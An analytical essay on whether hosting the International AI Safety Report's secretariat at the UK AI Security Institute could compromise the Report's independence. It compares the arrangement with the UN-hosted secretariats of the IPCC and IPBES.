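# Who Hosts the Secretariat: Government Hosts and the Independence of International AI Assessments

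## The International AI Safety Report and its government host

The International AI Safety Report reviews scientific research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and how developers and governments can manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition: an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025, two shorter key updates in October and November 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on the drafts.

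Scientists from outside the UK government write the International AI Safety Report, but most of the staff who organise their work belong to the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). One national government therefore hosts an assessment that many governments use, which raises the question of how much that government can affect the result.

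### Assessments, secretariats and hosts

An assessment is a review of existing research that many experts write for governments, without recommending policies. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and a sister body, IPBES, produces them for biodiversity. Ministers planned the AI Report along the same lines. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), they promised a summary of "the best of existing research" with no policy or regulatory recommendations.

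Such a project needs a secretariat to run it, because its hundred contributors have jobs elsewhere. The secretariat's staff recruit people, draw up the schedule, convene meetings, collate reviewers' comments, and edit and publish the report. The host is the organisation that houses and employs these staff, who follow its administrative rules.

In principle, the scientists decide what an assessment contains and the secretariat serves them. For the AI Report, the Chair has final authority over scope, writers and wording. The host still matters because many of the decisions that shape an assessment are administrative. Suppose that several hundred review comments arrive three weeks before a deadline. The finished chapter will depend partly on how many staff are free to sort the comments, how they group them for the writers, and whether the deadline can move. Someone in the host organisation may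 decide all of this without reading the draft. A host with a stake in the findings could use such decisions to its advantage. It could also supply competent staff and not interfere, as hosts usually promise.

### How the UK came to host

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A week earlier, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had proposed that a "truly global expert panel" publish a report on the state of AI science. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he took the idea from how governments had set up the IPCC. He told the summit that every country had committed to nominate experts and that Bengio had agreed to chair the first report.

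The formal text is *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement that the UK issued on 2 November as chair of the summit. In it, the countries present agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). One of those countries, the UK, commissioned Bengio to lead the report "as host of the AI Safety Summit".

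The secretariat came about in much the same way. In a single sentence of the policy paper that founded the Institute, the UK government announced that the Institute would "house the Secretariat for the Chair" and said it expected the Institute's own research to "also inform the Report". So ministers intended from the beginning that the host would supply evidence as well as staff.

Official descriptions of this origin vary in how much they emphasize the UK's role. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament after the summit recorded that all countries present had "welcomed the UK's initiative". *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, on Bengio's website, instead describes an "international mandate" from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. DSIT's press release for the first full edition, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*,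 describes the Report as "mandated by more than 30 countries", with operational support from DSIT. A year later, the Chair's own office described the Report as "commissioned by the UK Government" in the full text of its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), distributed by PR Newswire.

The two accounts are compatible, since there was both a collective agreement and a national commission, but they suggest different answers about whom the secretariat works for. If the Report rests on a mandate from 30 countries, all 30 have some standing to object to how the host behaves, whereas complaints about a UK commission would naturally go to the UK government. Member governments govern the IPCC and IPBES through plenaries, but the Bletchley statement did not give the AI Report a comparable body.

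### The Institute's place in government

The Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The founding paper turned the Taskforce into the Institute on the day of the paper's release. The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, the cabinet minister who heads DSIT, presented it to Parliament. The paper gave the Institute three tasks: testing advanced AI systems, researching AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The Institute is not a regulator and does not decide whether a company may release a model.

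The AI Security Institute has since become a large operation. It describes itself as a research organisation "in the heart of the UK government", with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before release and briefs policymakers in the UK and allied governments on the results. Its director, Henry de Zoete, previously advised the prime minister on AI. The Report's secretariat, with about nine people from the Institute, is a small part of the Institute's work.

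The Institute studies the same questions that the Report reviews, from cyberattacks to loss of control, so the Report's writers may have to weigh their own host's research. The Institute also relies on the goodwill of AI companies. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that the Institute's research would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", which the companies had pledged to provide. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung reported that the Institute had evaluated 16 models and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that had cooperated. The Report examines these companies' products and safeguards. Ministers also had national aims. The founding paper refers to making the UK "a global hub for safety research" and clearing the way for wider adoption of AI in the country.

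All of this gives the host an interest in what the Report says, whereas an organisation that only rented out office space and ran a payroll might have none. It is not evidence that anyone at the Institute has tilted the text.

The Institute also answers to ministers, who created it through a policy paper and later changed its name. In late 2024, Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, welcomed a government plan to give it a statutory basis through an Act of Parliament. They called this a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work, which implies that the Institute did not yet have the independence it needed. They were referring to its dealings with AI developers, not to the Report, but a secretariat inside the Institute can hardly be more secure than the Institute itself.

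The UK government also has other roles in the Report. Like the other participating governments, it nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, who for the interim version was Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. A DSIT minister signed a foreword to the interim version and to both full editions, sometimes alongside a minister from the country holding the next AI summit. In the interim version, the secretariat also thanked the Institute and other British organisations for their "support, comments, and feedback". This is a minor detail, but it shows that the host commented on at least one text while also housing the people who handled comments.

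### Hosting since 2023

The founding paper named only the Institute as the secretariat's home, but the secretariat had a second part by the time the first text appeared. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed a "UK Government Secretariat hosted by the AI Safety Institute", without naming its staff. Beneath it, the report named one person, Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec where Bengio was scientific director. Mila has been part of the secretariat in every publication, though the number of its people later changed.

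*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, named eight staff from the Institute and two from Mila. The first key update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), listed nine and five that October. The second, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), listed eight and five in November, and the February 2026 edition listed nine and five. The Institute's share of the names therefore fell from eight in ten to a little under two thirds. These counts don't show who worked full time or how the two groups divided the tasks. Still, the Chair has more support from outside the UK government than he had at the start, and it comes from an institute with which he has close ties.

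Public descriptions have been slower to reflect this. The press release for the February 2026 edition, issued from Montreal under the name of the Chair's office, still placed the secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute without mentioning Mila. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, from the Office of the Chair, listed two contacts for journalists, one at Mila and one at DSIT.

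The UK never presented its role as permanent. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued that the work needed "a permanent institutional home". The UK government accepted the principle when it released the first full edition on 29 January 2025. According to its web page for that edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a "suitable long-term international home". The government repeated this commitment in a press release that day and added that discussions on the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the network of national AI safety institutes, among others, would inform the choice.

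The undertaking has no deadline, no criteria for a suitable home, and no procedure for the countries to agree on one. The same sentence limits Bengio's renewed term as Chair to 2025 but gives no end date for the host's term. If the countries never agree, the UK remains the host. This avoids a gap in support, which would be serious for a project on a yearly cycle, but it also means that a temporary arrangement can become a lasting one without anyone acting.

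On 14 February 2025, the AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute. It continued to host the secretariat, and the October key update was the first of the Report's publications to list it as a contributor under its new name. Bengio stayed on as Chair beyond 2025. He now also co-chairs a separate UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released its first thematic brief in September 2026. The Report's February 2026 edition appears to be its latest, and neither a third edition nor a new host had been publicly announced by autumn 2026.

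### Real and perceived independence

People who call an assessment independent may mean either real or perceived independence. Real independence means that the text, timing and staffing would have been the same if the host had no stake in the result. Perceived independence means that governments, scientists and the public believe the host did not shape the result. An assessment can have one without the other, since people may suspect a scrupulous host because of who it is or fail to notice a host's meddling.

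Real independence is hard to establish because it would require comparing the assessment with the same one produced under an indifferent host, which doesn't exist. The available statements all come from people involved. In his forewords to the interim version and the first full edition, Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the UK government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists writing the Report. His 2026 foreword omits that sentence, though Bengio and colleagues state elsewhere in that edition that the writing team "had full discretion over its content". The UK government went further, claiming on its web page for the 2025 edition that there had been "no industry or government influence over the content".

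Bengio's assurance is more credible than the government's because he would have been the one under pressure and has a scientific reputation to lose. But all these assurances are about the report's content, and do not cover who decides how many staff the secretariat has or when an edition must be ready.

The Institute has at times made it harder for the Report to be seen as independent. In May 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* listed the interim version among the things "we" had done since February, between a technical blog post and the release of a software tool. Another page on its website, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, describes the interim version as "coordinated by AISI". That is a fair description of a secretariat's job, but a sceptical official in another country could still conclude that the Report is a product of the British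 government.

One of the three main ways a host could influence an assessment without writing any of it is by controlling staff. The host has this control if it hires and pays the secretariat's staff and can move them to other work. A Chair with full authority over the text can do little with that authority if the people who manage the review rounds leave halfway through.

Control over timing means being able to set or move the dates when drafts close and editions appear. The interim version and both full editions each came out shortly before an international AI summit (Seoul, Paris and then the India AI Impact Summit), and a fixed summit date determines how much recent research the writers can include. They stopped writing the January 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then shared early test results for its new model o3, which were far better than those of earlier systems, and Bengio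 had to address them in a separate note at the front.

Control over publication covers who owns the text, who publishes it, and whether anyone could delay or withhold it. The UK government first released the 2025 edition on its own website, but later withdrew that page and directed readers to a separate site for the Report.

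## What the Report's written rules give the host

The only public rules for producing the Report appear to be the 33 short numbered paragraphs of "principles and procedures" in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The government released them on 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. According to its press release that day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the rules drew on good practice at similar bodies such as the IPCC.

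Neither document names the people who drafted the rules. The government later wrote, on its web page for the January 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues, that the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel had agreed to the rules. But it had announced the panel's members and the rules on the same day, so the members either agreed to the text before their names were public or accepted it once it was in place. Officials working with Bengio probably prepared the draft, but no published account confirms this.

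The opening paragraphs set out aims and principles. Reports should draw on a broad range of views, cite high-quality sources and acknowledge disagreement among experts. The rules that divide powers begin at paragraph 16.

### Who decides and who advises

Paragraphs 16 and 17 give the Chair "ultimate responsibility" for a report and final authority over it, but the secretariat has a task at every stage where the Chair has a power.

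| Matter | The Chair | The secretariat | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decides | Advises the Chair | 17, 29 |
| Writers | Appoints them | Manages recruitment and advises on who they should be | 17, 18, 27 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Chairs its meetings | Leads its formation with the nominating countries and convenes it | 24, 28 |
| Comments and edits | Decides the final wording | Collates the panel's comments, coordinates edits and advises on suitability for a policy audience | 17, 28, 30 |
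| Disputes | Seeks consensus, then decides | Seeks consensus together with the Chair | 31, 32 |

Some of this work is clerical, such as booking meetings, but much of it is advice on substance. Under paragraph 29, the secretariat advises the Chair "in all their duties", which is broad enough to include setting a report's scope, choosing writers and ruling on disputes.

Paragraph 30, on suitability for a policy audience, looks more modest, but advice on this can still change what readers take away. Civil servants are well placed to give it because they know what ministers and their advisers read. However, many officials will read only the executive summary, and anyone who suggests shortening it is also suggesting which findings to leave out.

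### The path of a contested sentence

This example is hypothetical, but its steps come from the rules. A draft chapter contains the sentence "Testing by government institutes before release has made leading AI models safer." The Institute does such testing, so keeping the sentence would benefit the host. A panel member objects that most of the evidence comes from the institutes themselves.

The host may have influenced the sentence before anyone wrote it, because the secretariat manages the recruitment of writers. A Chair who needs an expert on model testing within a fortnight will probably choose from the secretariat's shortlist. If that list includes three people who have worked with the Institute and nobody who has criticised it, the Chair still chooses freely, but from candidates the host selected. Bengio knows many of the researchers himself and could add names.

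The secretariat then convenes the panel, which should meet at least twice for each report. The rules do not cover who sets the agenda or how long members have to read a draft. Either could determine whether the objection comes up. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Ireland's panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, described himself as a conduit to AI experts at Irish universities. A member who works this way needs time to pass on the draft and gather replies.

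Next, the secretariat collates the panel's comments, which is probably the stage where it can most affect the outcome. If six members comment on the sentence, four might think the evidence is too weak, one might ask for another citation, and one might want stronger wording. The secretariat could tell the writers that four of the six consider the claim unsupported, or that members had mixed views about its strength. Both summaries are true, but a writer would be more likely to cut the sentence after reading the first. Staff can also file the objection under "evidence" or "wording", place it on the first page or the ninth, and mark it as essential or optional. They may do all this in good faith, since somebody has to turn the comments into a usable list.

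One of those comments may come from the secretariat's own department. For the January 2025 edition, the UK's member of the panel that advises Bengio was Chris Johnson, Chief Scientific Adviser at DSIT, and he was still on the panel's July 2025 list. The secretariat's British staff therefore have to treat a senior colleague's comments the same as those from other governments' nominees. The rules do not provide for staff to step aside, either in this situation or when a passage concerns the Institute's own research.

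The secretariat also coordinates the edits that follow. Suppose a staff member forwards the objection to the writer and suggests a compromise: "Testing by government institutes before release has helped developers find weaknesses in leading AI models." This claim is easier to defend, and a writer short of time may accept it. If so, the host's staff will have written a sentence of the Report that still reflects well on the Institute, even though the host has decided nothing.

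If the panel member is still unhappy, paragraph 31 has both the Chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, so the secretariat does more here than take notes. Speaking order can affect whether a consensus emerges. In Apolitical's *What characterises a good President and a good Presidency?*, Yvo de Boer, a former head of the UN climate secretariat, describes a Japanese negotiator who kept rejecting proposals although her minister had told her to go along with the consensus. Because of where she sat, the organisers always asked her first, before there was a consensus to join, so she said no. The problem disappeared when they started from the other end of the table. De Boer told this as a story about good management, but an organiser who preferred a particular answer could use the same technique. On the Report's panel, a member with mild doubts might drop them after hearing ten colleagues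 accept the sentence.

When no consensus is reached, the Chair decides. He may well want a briefing on the dispute first, and the staff who brief him may be the same people who summarised the comments, suggested the compromise and spoke to the objecting member.

Panel members receive a near-final version of the Report, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules do not cover who writes these notes or how long they may be. They give this right only to panel members, so a writer or senior adviser who thought the edits had distorted a chapter would not have it.

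Seoighe used this option in the interim version. Bengio included two notes from him under the heading "Differing views", just before the glossary. In the first, he objected that the tone was "excessively negative" and could give the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. In the second, he asked for future editions to cover several more topics, including human rights assessments, whose omission he considered significant. Both notes are in the third person ("Noted concern that..."), so they read like minutes of his views rather than a statement by him. None of the other 31 panel members recorded a differing view. They may have agreed with the text or had reservations that did not seem worth a public note.

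Seoighe's comment on human rights, at least, had an effect. He told Silicon Republic in January 2025 that Ireland had raised objections to earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had addressed them in later versions. He added that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group. By "the team in the UK" he may have meant the secretariat or, loosely, everyone working on the Report. Either way, he associated the response with the UK, although the rules gave the decision to a Chair in Montreal.

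His experience is good evidence that the process can respond to criticism, but weaker evidence of the host's neutrality, because the Institute had no obvious stake in the passages on human rights. A dispute over the value of the Institute's own testing would be a harder test of its neutrality, but there is no public record of one.

### What the rules leave open

Most of the gaps in the rules would matter only if the Chair and the host came into conflict. The rules do not cover who appoints the Chair, how long the Chair serves or who could remove him. Bengio has stayed on since 2025 without a published term. If the UK alone chooses his successor, the host will have selected the person with final authority over the text. A Chair who hoped for another term might also avoid quarrels with the host. Bengio has little reason to be cautious, since his reputation doesn't depend on the post, but a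 less prominent scientist might have more.

The rules also do not specify whom the secretariat answers to. Its staff should meet the Chair regularly and advise him, but the rules do not require them to follow his instructions. If Bengio asked for the panel's comments in full and a manager at the Institute told the staff to send a summary, the rules would not determine whose instruction prevailed.

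The Chair decides what the Report contains and the secretariat has to deliver it on time, but the rules also do not address whether the host may delay or stop a finished text. They do give the Crown copyright in the first two publications. The rules do not require anyone to publish the panel's comments or the writers' replies, so outsiders cannot check how the secretariat summarised an objection or compare what the panel asked for with what changed.

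Paragraph 14 calls for a review and update of the rules before further reports, but doesn't assign the job to anyone. Paragraph 15 limits the provisions that follow it, including all the powers in the table above, to the first two publications, the interim version and the January 2025 edition. On a literal reading, the Chair's authority over the text and the panel's right to record dissent both lapsed after January 2025.

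No revised rules seem to be public. The government's web page for the rules governing Bengio and his panel lists one update since February 2024, a new list of panel members in July 2025. The page still describes the 2024 rules as the ones in use, including the option to note dissent, and refers to a second report still to come. Most likely, everyone carried on under the old rules without formally extending them. This may cause no problems while relations are good, but in a serious dispute the Chair would have to rely on a document that no longer clearly applied.

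In the opening pages of the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the process without mentioning the 2024 rules or a replacement. Outside specialists review the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society, and the writers and the Chair incorporate comments "where appropriate". The Chair still has ultimate responsibility. The panel gave "technical feedback only", a restriction that does not appear in the 2024 rules. The table of contents lists no section for differing views, perhaps because members had none to record or because they no longer had the option.

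The review has also grown. Bengio excluded companies from the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them and civil society groups to send evidence for the next edition to the secretariat's DSIT mailbox. The 2026 acknowledgements list 18 reviewers from industry, about 30 from civil society and about 70 informal reviewers. The government credited the secretariat with organising the 2025 review. If the secretariat also organised the 2026 review, the host's staff handled comments from far more people than were on the panel the 2024 rules made them responsible for.

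### Whether the Chair's final say is enough

Defenders of the arrangement can argue that the secretariat's influence does not matter as long as Bengio, the Chair, can overrule it. He knows the research well enough to notice a slanted account, and he can reject the names on a shortlist, ask for the original comments, and restore a sentence that staff have softened. More than 30 writers work on the text, and panel members from other countries would probably notice if their comments had disappeared. A host that interfered would risk a public protest from a Turing Award winner. Bengio has given no sign of conflict with the secretariat. On his website, he called the interim version's secretariat "incredibly well organized, agile and thoughtful", which praises its competence but does not address its neutrality.

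The Chair's final say covers only the questions that reach him. He can correct a slanted summary if he suspects the slant, but he is much less likely to correct an omission, because nothing in the draft shows that a comment is missing. He also has other demanding posts and cannot examine every comment on a report of this length, so on most points he has to trust what his staff and lead writers tell him.

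Political scientists have studied this problem in treaty secretariats. Jinnah (2014), in *Post-Treaty Politics*, noted that on paper these secretariats collect information, communicate with governments and coordinate diplomacy. She argued that in practice they can also affect how states allocate resources and cooperate, and how much power states have over one another.

*Managers of Global Change*, edited by Biermann and Siebenhüner (2009), is an earlier set of case studies on environmental bodies. According to *Introduction* (Jörgens, Kolleck and Well, 2024), the research review that opens a later book on the subject, the project identified three forms of influence. Cognitive influence acts on what governments know and believe, normative influence works through the negotiation of rules, and executive influence comes from helping to carry out agreements. Cognitive influence matters most for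 the Report, which exists to inform governments. Executive influence hardly applies, since the Report contains nothing for governments to carry out.

The case studies show that small secretariats can have lasting effects. In *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene*, Biermann recalled that staff at the UN desertification convention had kept the concept of "desertification" more prominent than it would otherwise have been. Jörgens and colleagues also cite Jinnah's finding about the biodiversity convention. Its member states had adopted various tools for managing overlaps with other treaties, and she traced nearly all of them to one document the secretariat wrote in 1995.

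The same review found that the biodiversity secretariat traditionally drafted decisions for the member states. Governments usually amended or rewrote the drafts on highly contested issues, but often passed the secretariat's text on technical issues with only minor changes. If the Report works the same way, the sentence about government testing would be relatively safe, because a panel member had objected to it and others would look at it closely. The host would have more influence over sentences that seemed too technical to argue about, such as a definition of a successful test or a choice between two benchmarks.

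In *A Special Relationship*, a study of the UN climate negotiations, Depledge (2007) argued that chairs and secretariats need each other, because the chair has the political authority to lead and the secretariat has intellectual resources that make this leadership more effective. The parallel with the Report is only partial, because Bengio is a leading scientist in its field and needs less help with the substance. He still depends on the secretariat to know who has commented, what they want and which disagreements remain.

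The research has limits even in its own field. Jinnah devoted a chapter to the limits of secretariat influence, with the treaty on trade in endangered species as the example. Jörgens and colleagues acknowledge that clear examples of influence are still fairly scarce. Secretariats often work out of sight and hide their preferences or present them as someone else's, so it is hard to show that they caused a result. Influence on the Report would be hard to show for the same reason. No case of interference is known, which is mildly reassuring, but the published record would probably look much the same if small interventions had taken place.

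Biermann and Siebenhüner defined international bureaucracies as bodies beyond the formal direct control of any single national government. There is also a more basic difference, which is that most of the Report's secretariat falls outside this definition because its staff work for the UK. The research mainly concerns officials who escape the control of the governments they serve and pursue their own aims, whereas the concern with the Report is that one government may have too much control over the officials. In both cases officials can have influence through summaries, first drafts and the order of business, but with the Report that influence could serve the government's aims as well as the staff's.

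This difference matters more under Jörgens and colleagues' explanation of secretariat autonomy, in which a secretariat that answers to many governments can gain freedom to act by siding with some of them against others. The Institute's staff answer to one government, so they cannot do this. They may therefore be less likely than UN officials to promote their own ideas, but also less able to resist pressure from above.

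An assessment body with many member governments can still depend on a minority of them for most of its money. Biermann pointed out that the IPCC relied on 17 countries for 95% of its income, and the IPBES secretariat on four countries for 77%. He wondered what would happen if an assessment went strongly against the interests of the countries paying for it.

The 2024 rules do not require the secretariat to give the Chair and the writers the panel's comments in full, so they may receive only the secretariat's summary. This matters because, with the original comments, they could check any summary that looked doubtful, and the five secretariat members at Mila could help them.

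## How UN bodies host the IPCC and IPBES secretariats

The 2024 rules for the AI Report leave open whom its secretariat answers to. Governments and UN officials have disagreed in writing about the same question at the IPCC. The member governments of IPBES, a younger body, mostly settled it at their first session.

The word "host" causes some of the confusion because it can refer to a country, an employer or a body that gives instructions. Switzerland hosts the IPCC secretariat in that the offices are in Geneva. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and climate, hosts it by housing it and employing most of its staff. The IPCC's plenary gives the secretariat its tasks, which people sometimes also call hosting. The UK is both the host country and the employer for the Institute's part of the AI Report's secretariat.

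### The IPCC's two parent organisations

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) established the IPCC in 1988 under a mandate from their governing bodies, and the UN General Assembly endorsed its creation that December. The IPCC now has 195 members, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN negotiations.

The IPCC secretariat's legal basis is a memorandum of understanding between WMO and UNEP that took effect in May 1989. According to UNEP and WMO's *Review of the IPCC Processes and Procedures* (2012), a set of comments for the IPCC's plenary, the memorandum provides for a joint secretariat at WMO in Geneva, stays in force for as long as the IPCC's activities continue, and requires both organisations to consent to any change in the secretariat's terms of reference. On this reading, the IPCC's member governments could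 not change those terms through the plenary even if they all agreed.

The plenary's own powers cover the assessments. According to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by an organisation of national science academies, the plenary decides the IPCC's structure, procedures and programme of work and approves the summaries for policymakers. It also elects the Chair and the other members of the Bureau, the group of scientists who oversee the reports. The plenary approves the budget, but the secretariat has to manage the money under WMO's financial rules.

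Staff follow the rules of whichever organisation employs them. In 2010, everyone in the Geneva office except the Deputy Secretary was a WMO employee. The Deputy Secretary came under UN staff regulations, because UNEP fills that post. The Secretary, who heads the secretariat, had to follow both sets of rules because both organisations had seconded her.

WMO's code of ethics required staff, including those in the IPCC secretariat, to disclose possible conflicts of interest and to stay out of any matter in which they had a special interest. When the InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC, the panel had no such policy for its Chair or authors, and it adopted one only in 2011.

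### What two reviews found in Geneva

In April 2008 the IPCC plenary asked a small task group to work out what the secretariat needed for the next assessment. An IPCC vice-chair and a British official led the group, with officials from the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States as members. They interviewed contacts at WMO, UNEP and the UN climate convention, as well as scientists who had run the previous assessment.

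The group's report to the IPCC (2009) found that the secretariat had nine posts, compared with five staff in 1988. The number of authors for each report had more than tripled since the Third Assessment Report of 2001. Staff regularly worked overtime, much of it unpaid. UNEP was responsible for the post of Deputy Secretary, which had been vacant for long periods and was still filled only temporarily. UNEP also sometimes expected the deputy to do UNEP work. None of this suggests that UNEP wanted to weaken the assessment, but a vacant post leaves the assessment with less help whether or not the host intends it.

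The group thought WMO's administrative rules generally protected the integrity of the finances, but did not always suit the IPCC and did not help transparency. The yearly budget showed only one overall figure for the secretariat, so governments approved its share without seeing how it would spend the money. Reporting lines were also complicated. The Secretary worked under WMO's supervision and reported to the IPCC Chair, WMO and UNEP, while the Deputy Secretary worked under the Secretary and reported to UNEP. In practice, most reporting was informal, between the Secretary and the Chair.

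The group also had to decide how far the secretariat should be involved in the science. The Secretary had asked for four and a half more posts, including two scientific officers. Most of the IPCC scientists and officials interviewed worried that the scientific posts would blur responsibilities within the IPCC and could delay reports at critical stages. The group recommended three administrative posts instead. It also rejected a suggestion that the secretariat set up a process to assess "grey literature" (material published outside peer-reviewed journals), because authors and the scientists leading each report should decide which evidence to include.

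The AI Report's 2024 rules give its secretariat a larger role in the report's content. People with long experience of IPCC assessments wanted the central staff to handle only administration. Their reasons were mostly practical, and they did not accuse WMO or UNEP of trying to influence findings. Still, a host has fewer chances to influence an assessment's content when the secretariat does only administrative work.

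The second review followed a scandal over errors that critics had found in the IPCC's 2007 report. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC Chair, Rajendra Pachauri, requested an independent review from the InterAcademy Council. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *35th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-35)* (2012) describes the background. One error concerned how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. The IPCC took more than a month after the mistake became widely known to issue a statement, and the statement did not make clear whether there had been an error. Its leaders blamed this partly on a lack of communications staff in the secretariat, where the lead communications post was vacant. It is unclear whether WMO's hiring rules contributed to the vacancy.

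The InterAcademy Council counted ten people in the IPCC secretariat, one of them a science officer. Some respondents to the Council's questionnaire considered the secretariat "political and ineffective", while others thought it did a fine job with too few people. The Council concluded that the secretariat could no longer do its work properly given its size, its job descriptions, and the staffing and budget restrictions that came from being inside a UN agency. This is the most direct criticism of UN hosting in the two reviews.

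The Council was more reassuring about interference. It found that the IPCC was legally a joint subsidiary of WMO and UNEP but had in practice operated as an independent organisation, over which the two seemed to exercise only "modest oversight". It based this finding partly on presentations by the heads of UNEP and WMO, who were unlikely to report their own interference, but the 2009 task group's account of informal dealings between the Secretary and the Chair also supports it.

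Travel caused less friction, but it shows how a host's ordinary rules can affect who takes part in an assessment. In 2009 the IPCC paid for an assistant in WMO's travel unit, who booked experts' trips under WMO's rules. These required the cheapest arrangements, though the head of the unit could approve minor exceptions, for instance to spare a traveller an extra visa. An expert flying from Bamako could miss an authors' meeting if the cheapest route required a transit visa and neither the visa nor an exception came in time.

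In June 2012 the IPCC plenary endorsed an "expression of concern" to WMO about how inflexibly it applied the travel rules to some experts and to Bureau members from developing countries. Member governments could not change the rules themselves because the rules belonged to WMO. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that, at the same session, the Secretary told governments that auditors had found no irregularities in the IPCC's accounts for 2010 and 2011. WMO's strictness may have contributed to that result.

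### The dispute over who controls the IPCC secretariat

The InterAcademy Council proposed replacing the Secretary, who headed the secretariat, with an Executive Director. Governments would elect this senior scientist in the plenary for the length of one assessment, about five to seven years. The Council thought the Secretary lacked the autonomy and responsibility of executive directors at other international organisations. Election would also have made the head of the secretariat depend on the plenary for the job, instead of on WMO and UNEP.

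Governments showed little interest. A new task group of 27 countries, co-chaired by the UK and Saudi Arabia, preferred to keep an appointed head. Under the proposal the IPCC (2011) circulated that April, the head would remain a WMO employee on renewable two-year contracts. WMO would have to consult a new Executive Committee of the IPCC's elected scientists about renewals and yearly appraisals, and the head's total time in the post might be limited to eight or ten years.

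The plenary adopted less than this when it met in Abu Dhabi a month later. The IPCC (2011) created the Executive Committee and decided that the head of the secretariat would remain an appointee, "in keeping with UN practice". It left its own role in hiring and contract renewals to a later review. The head joined the Executive Committee only as an advisory member, and the Secretary, Abdalah Mokssit, still had that status at the committee's June 2025 meeting, according to the meeting's conclusions (IPCC, 2025).

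The InterAcademy Council described intense negotiations before votes for the Bureau, and a secretariat head who had to campaign in the same way might owe favours to the governments that supported her. An appointee owes no such favours, but one on two-year contracts needs WMO to renew the contract two or three times during a single assessment. A cautious appointee might avoid annoying WMO when a renewal is near.

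The plenary's task group then tried to define whom the secretariat answered to. Under a draft that the IPCC (2012) sent to governments in May, the secretariat would be "accountable to the Panel", meaning the member governments, for carrying out its mandate. It would answer to its parent organisations, WMO and UNEP, only for managing resources. Formally, this would have made them providers of office services.

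UNEP and WMO objected to the draft in comments dated 7 June, the second day of the plenary's session in Geneva. They argued that because they had created the secretariat, it remained an integral part of both organisations and its staff had to follow their rules. They said the Secretary was accountable to their executive heads, who had defined the job in the memorandum. They also objected that the draft treated the IPCC as independent of them, like a body set up by treaty, when it was legally their joint panel. If governments wanted different terms, UNEP and WMO would take the plenary's recommendations into account, draft an amendment and have their executive heads sign it.

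At that session, the plenary dropped the section on accountability and adopted a list of the secretariat's "functions" (IPCC, 2012). An opening sentence ties the list to the 1989 memorandum. The secretariat must still support the plenary and carry out tasks that the plenary, the Bureau or the Executive Committee assigns, so governments kept the power to direct its work.

The IPCC plenary gained a little influence over hiring. It asked the IPCC Chair to continue giving input on the recruitment, yearly job plans and appraisals of the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, with help from some members of the Executive Committee. This input had to follow WMO's and UNEP's staff procedures. The Chair can therefore tell WMO that a candidate is unsuitable, but WMO and UNEP make the appointment.

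Only two years earlier, the InterAcademy Council had found that WMO and UNEP barely supervised the IPCC. Yet the two organizations defended their powers when the plenary tried to redefine them in writing. Similarly, the Institute might oppose a rule that put the AI Report's secretariat staff under Bengio's authority, even if it has never given them an instruction he disliked.

### How IPBES came to Bonn

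States, not UN agencies, founded IPBES. In June 2010, they met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to have an intergovernmental body linking science and policy on biodiversity. That December, the UN General Assembly "took note" of the agreement and asked UNEP to convene a plenary meeting to work out the details. The UN's legal office concluded that the Assembly had not established a UN body by taking note, according to IPBES's *History of the establishment of IPBES*.

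Ninety-four governments established IPBES as an independent intergovernmental body in Panama City on 21 April 2012. The date and the number come from the InterAcademy Partnership's *Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES)*. The founding resolution was not legally binding, and it left the new plenary to decide on the link with the UN system at its first session.

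At a meeting in Panama City, governments also chose where to base the secretariat. France, Germany, India, Kenya and South Korea had bid to host it, according to the IISD, the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Germany beat South Korea by 47 votes to 43 in the final round.

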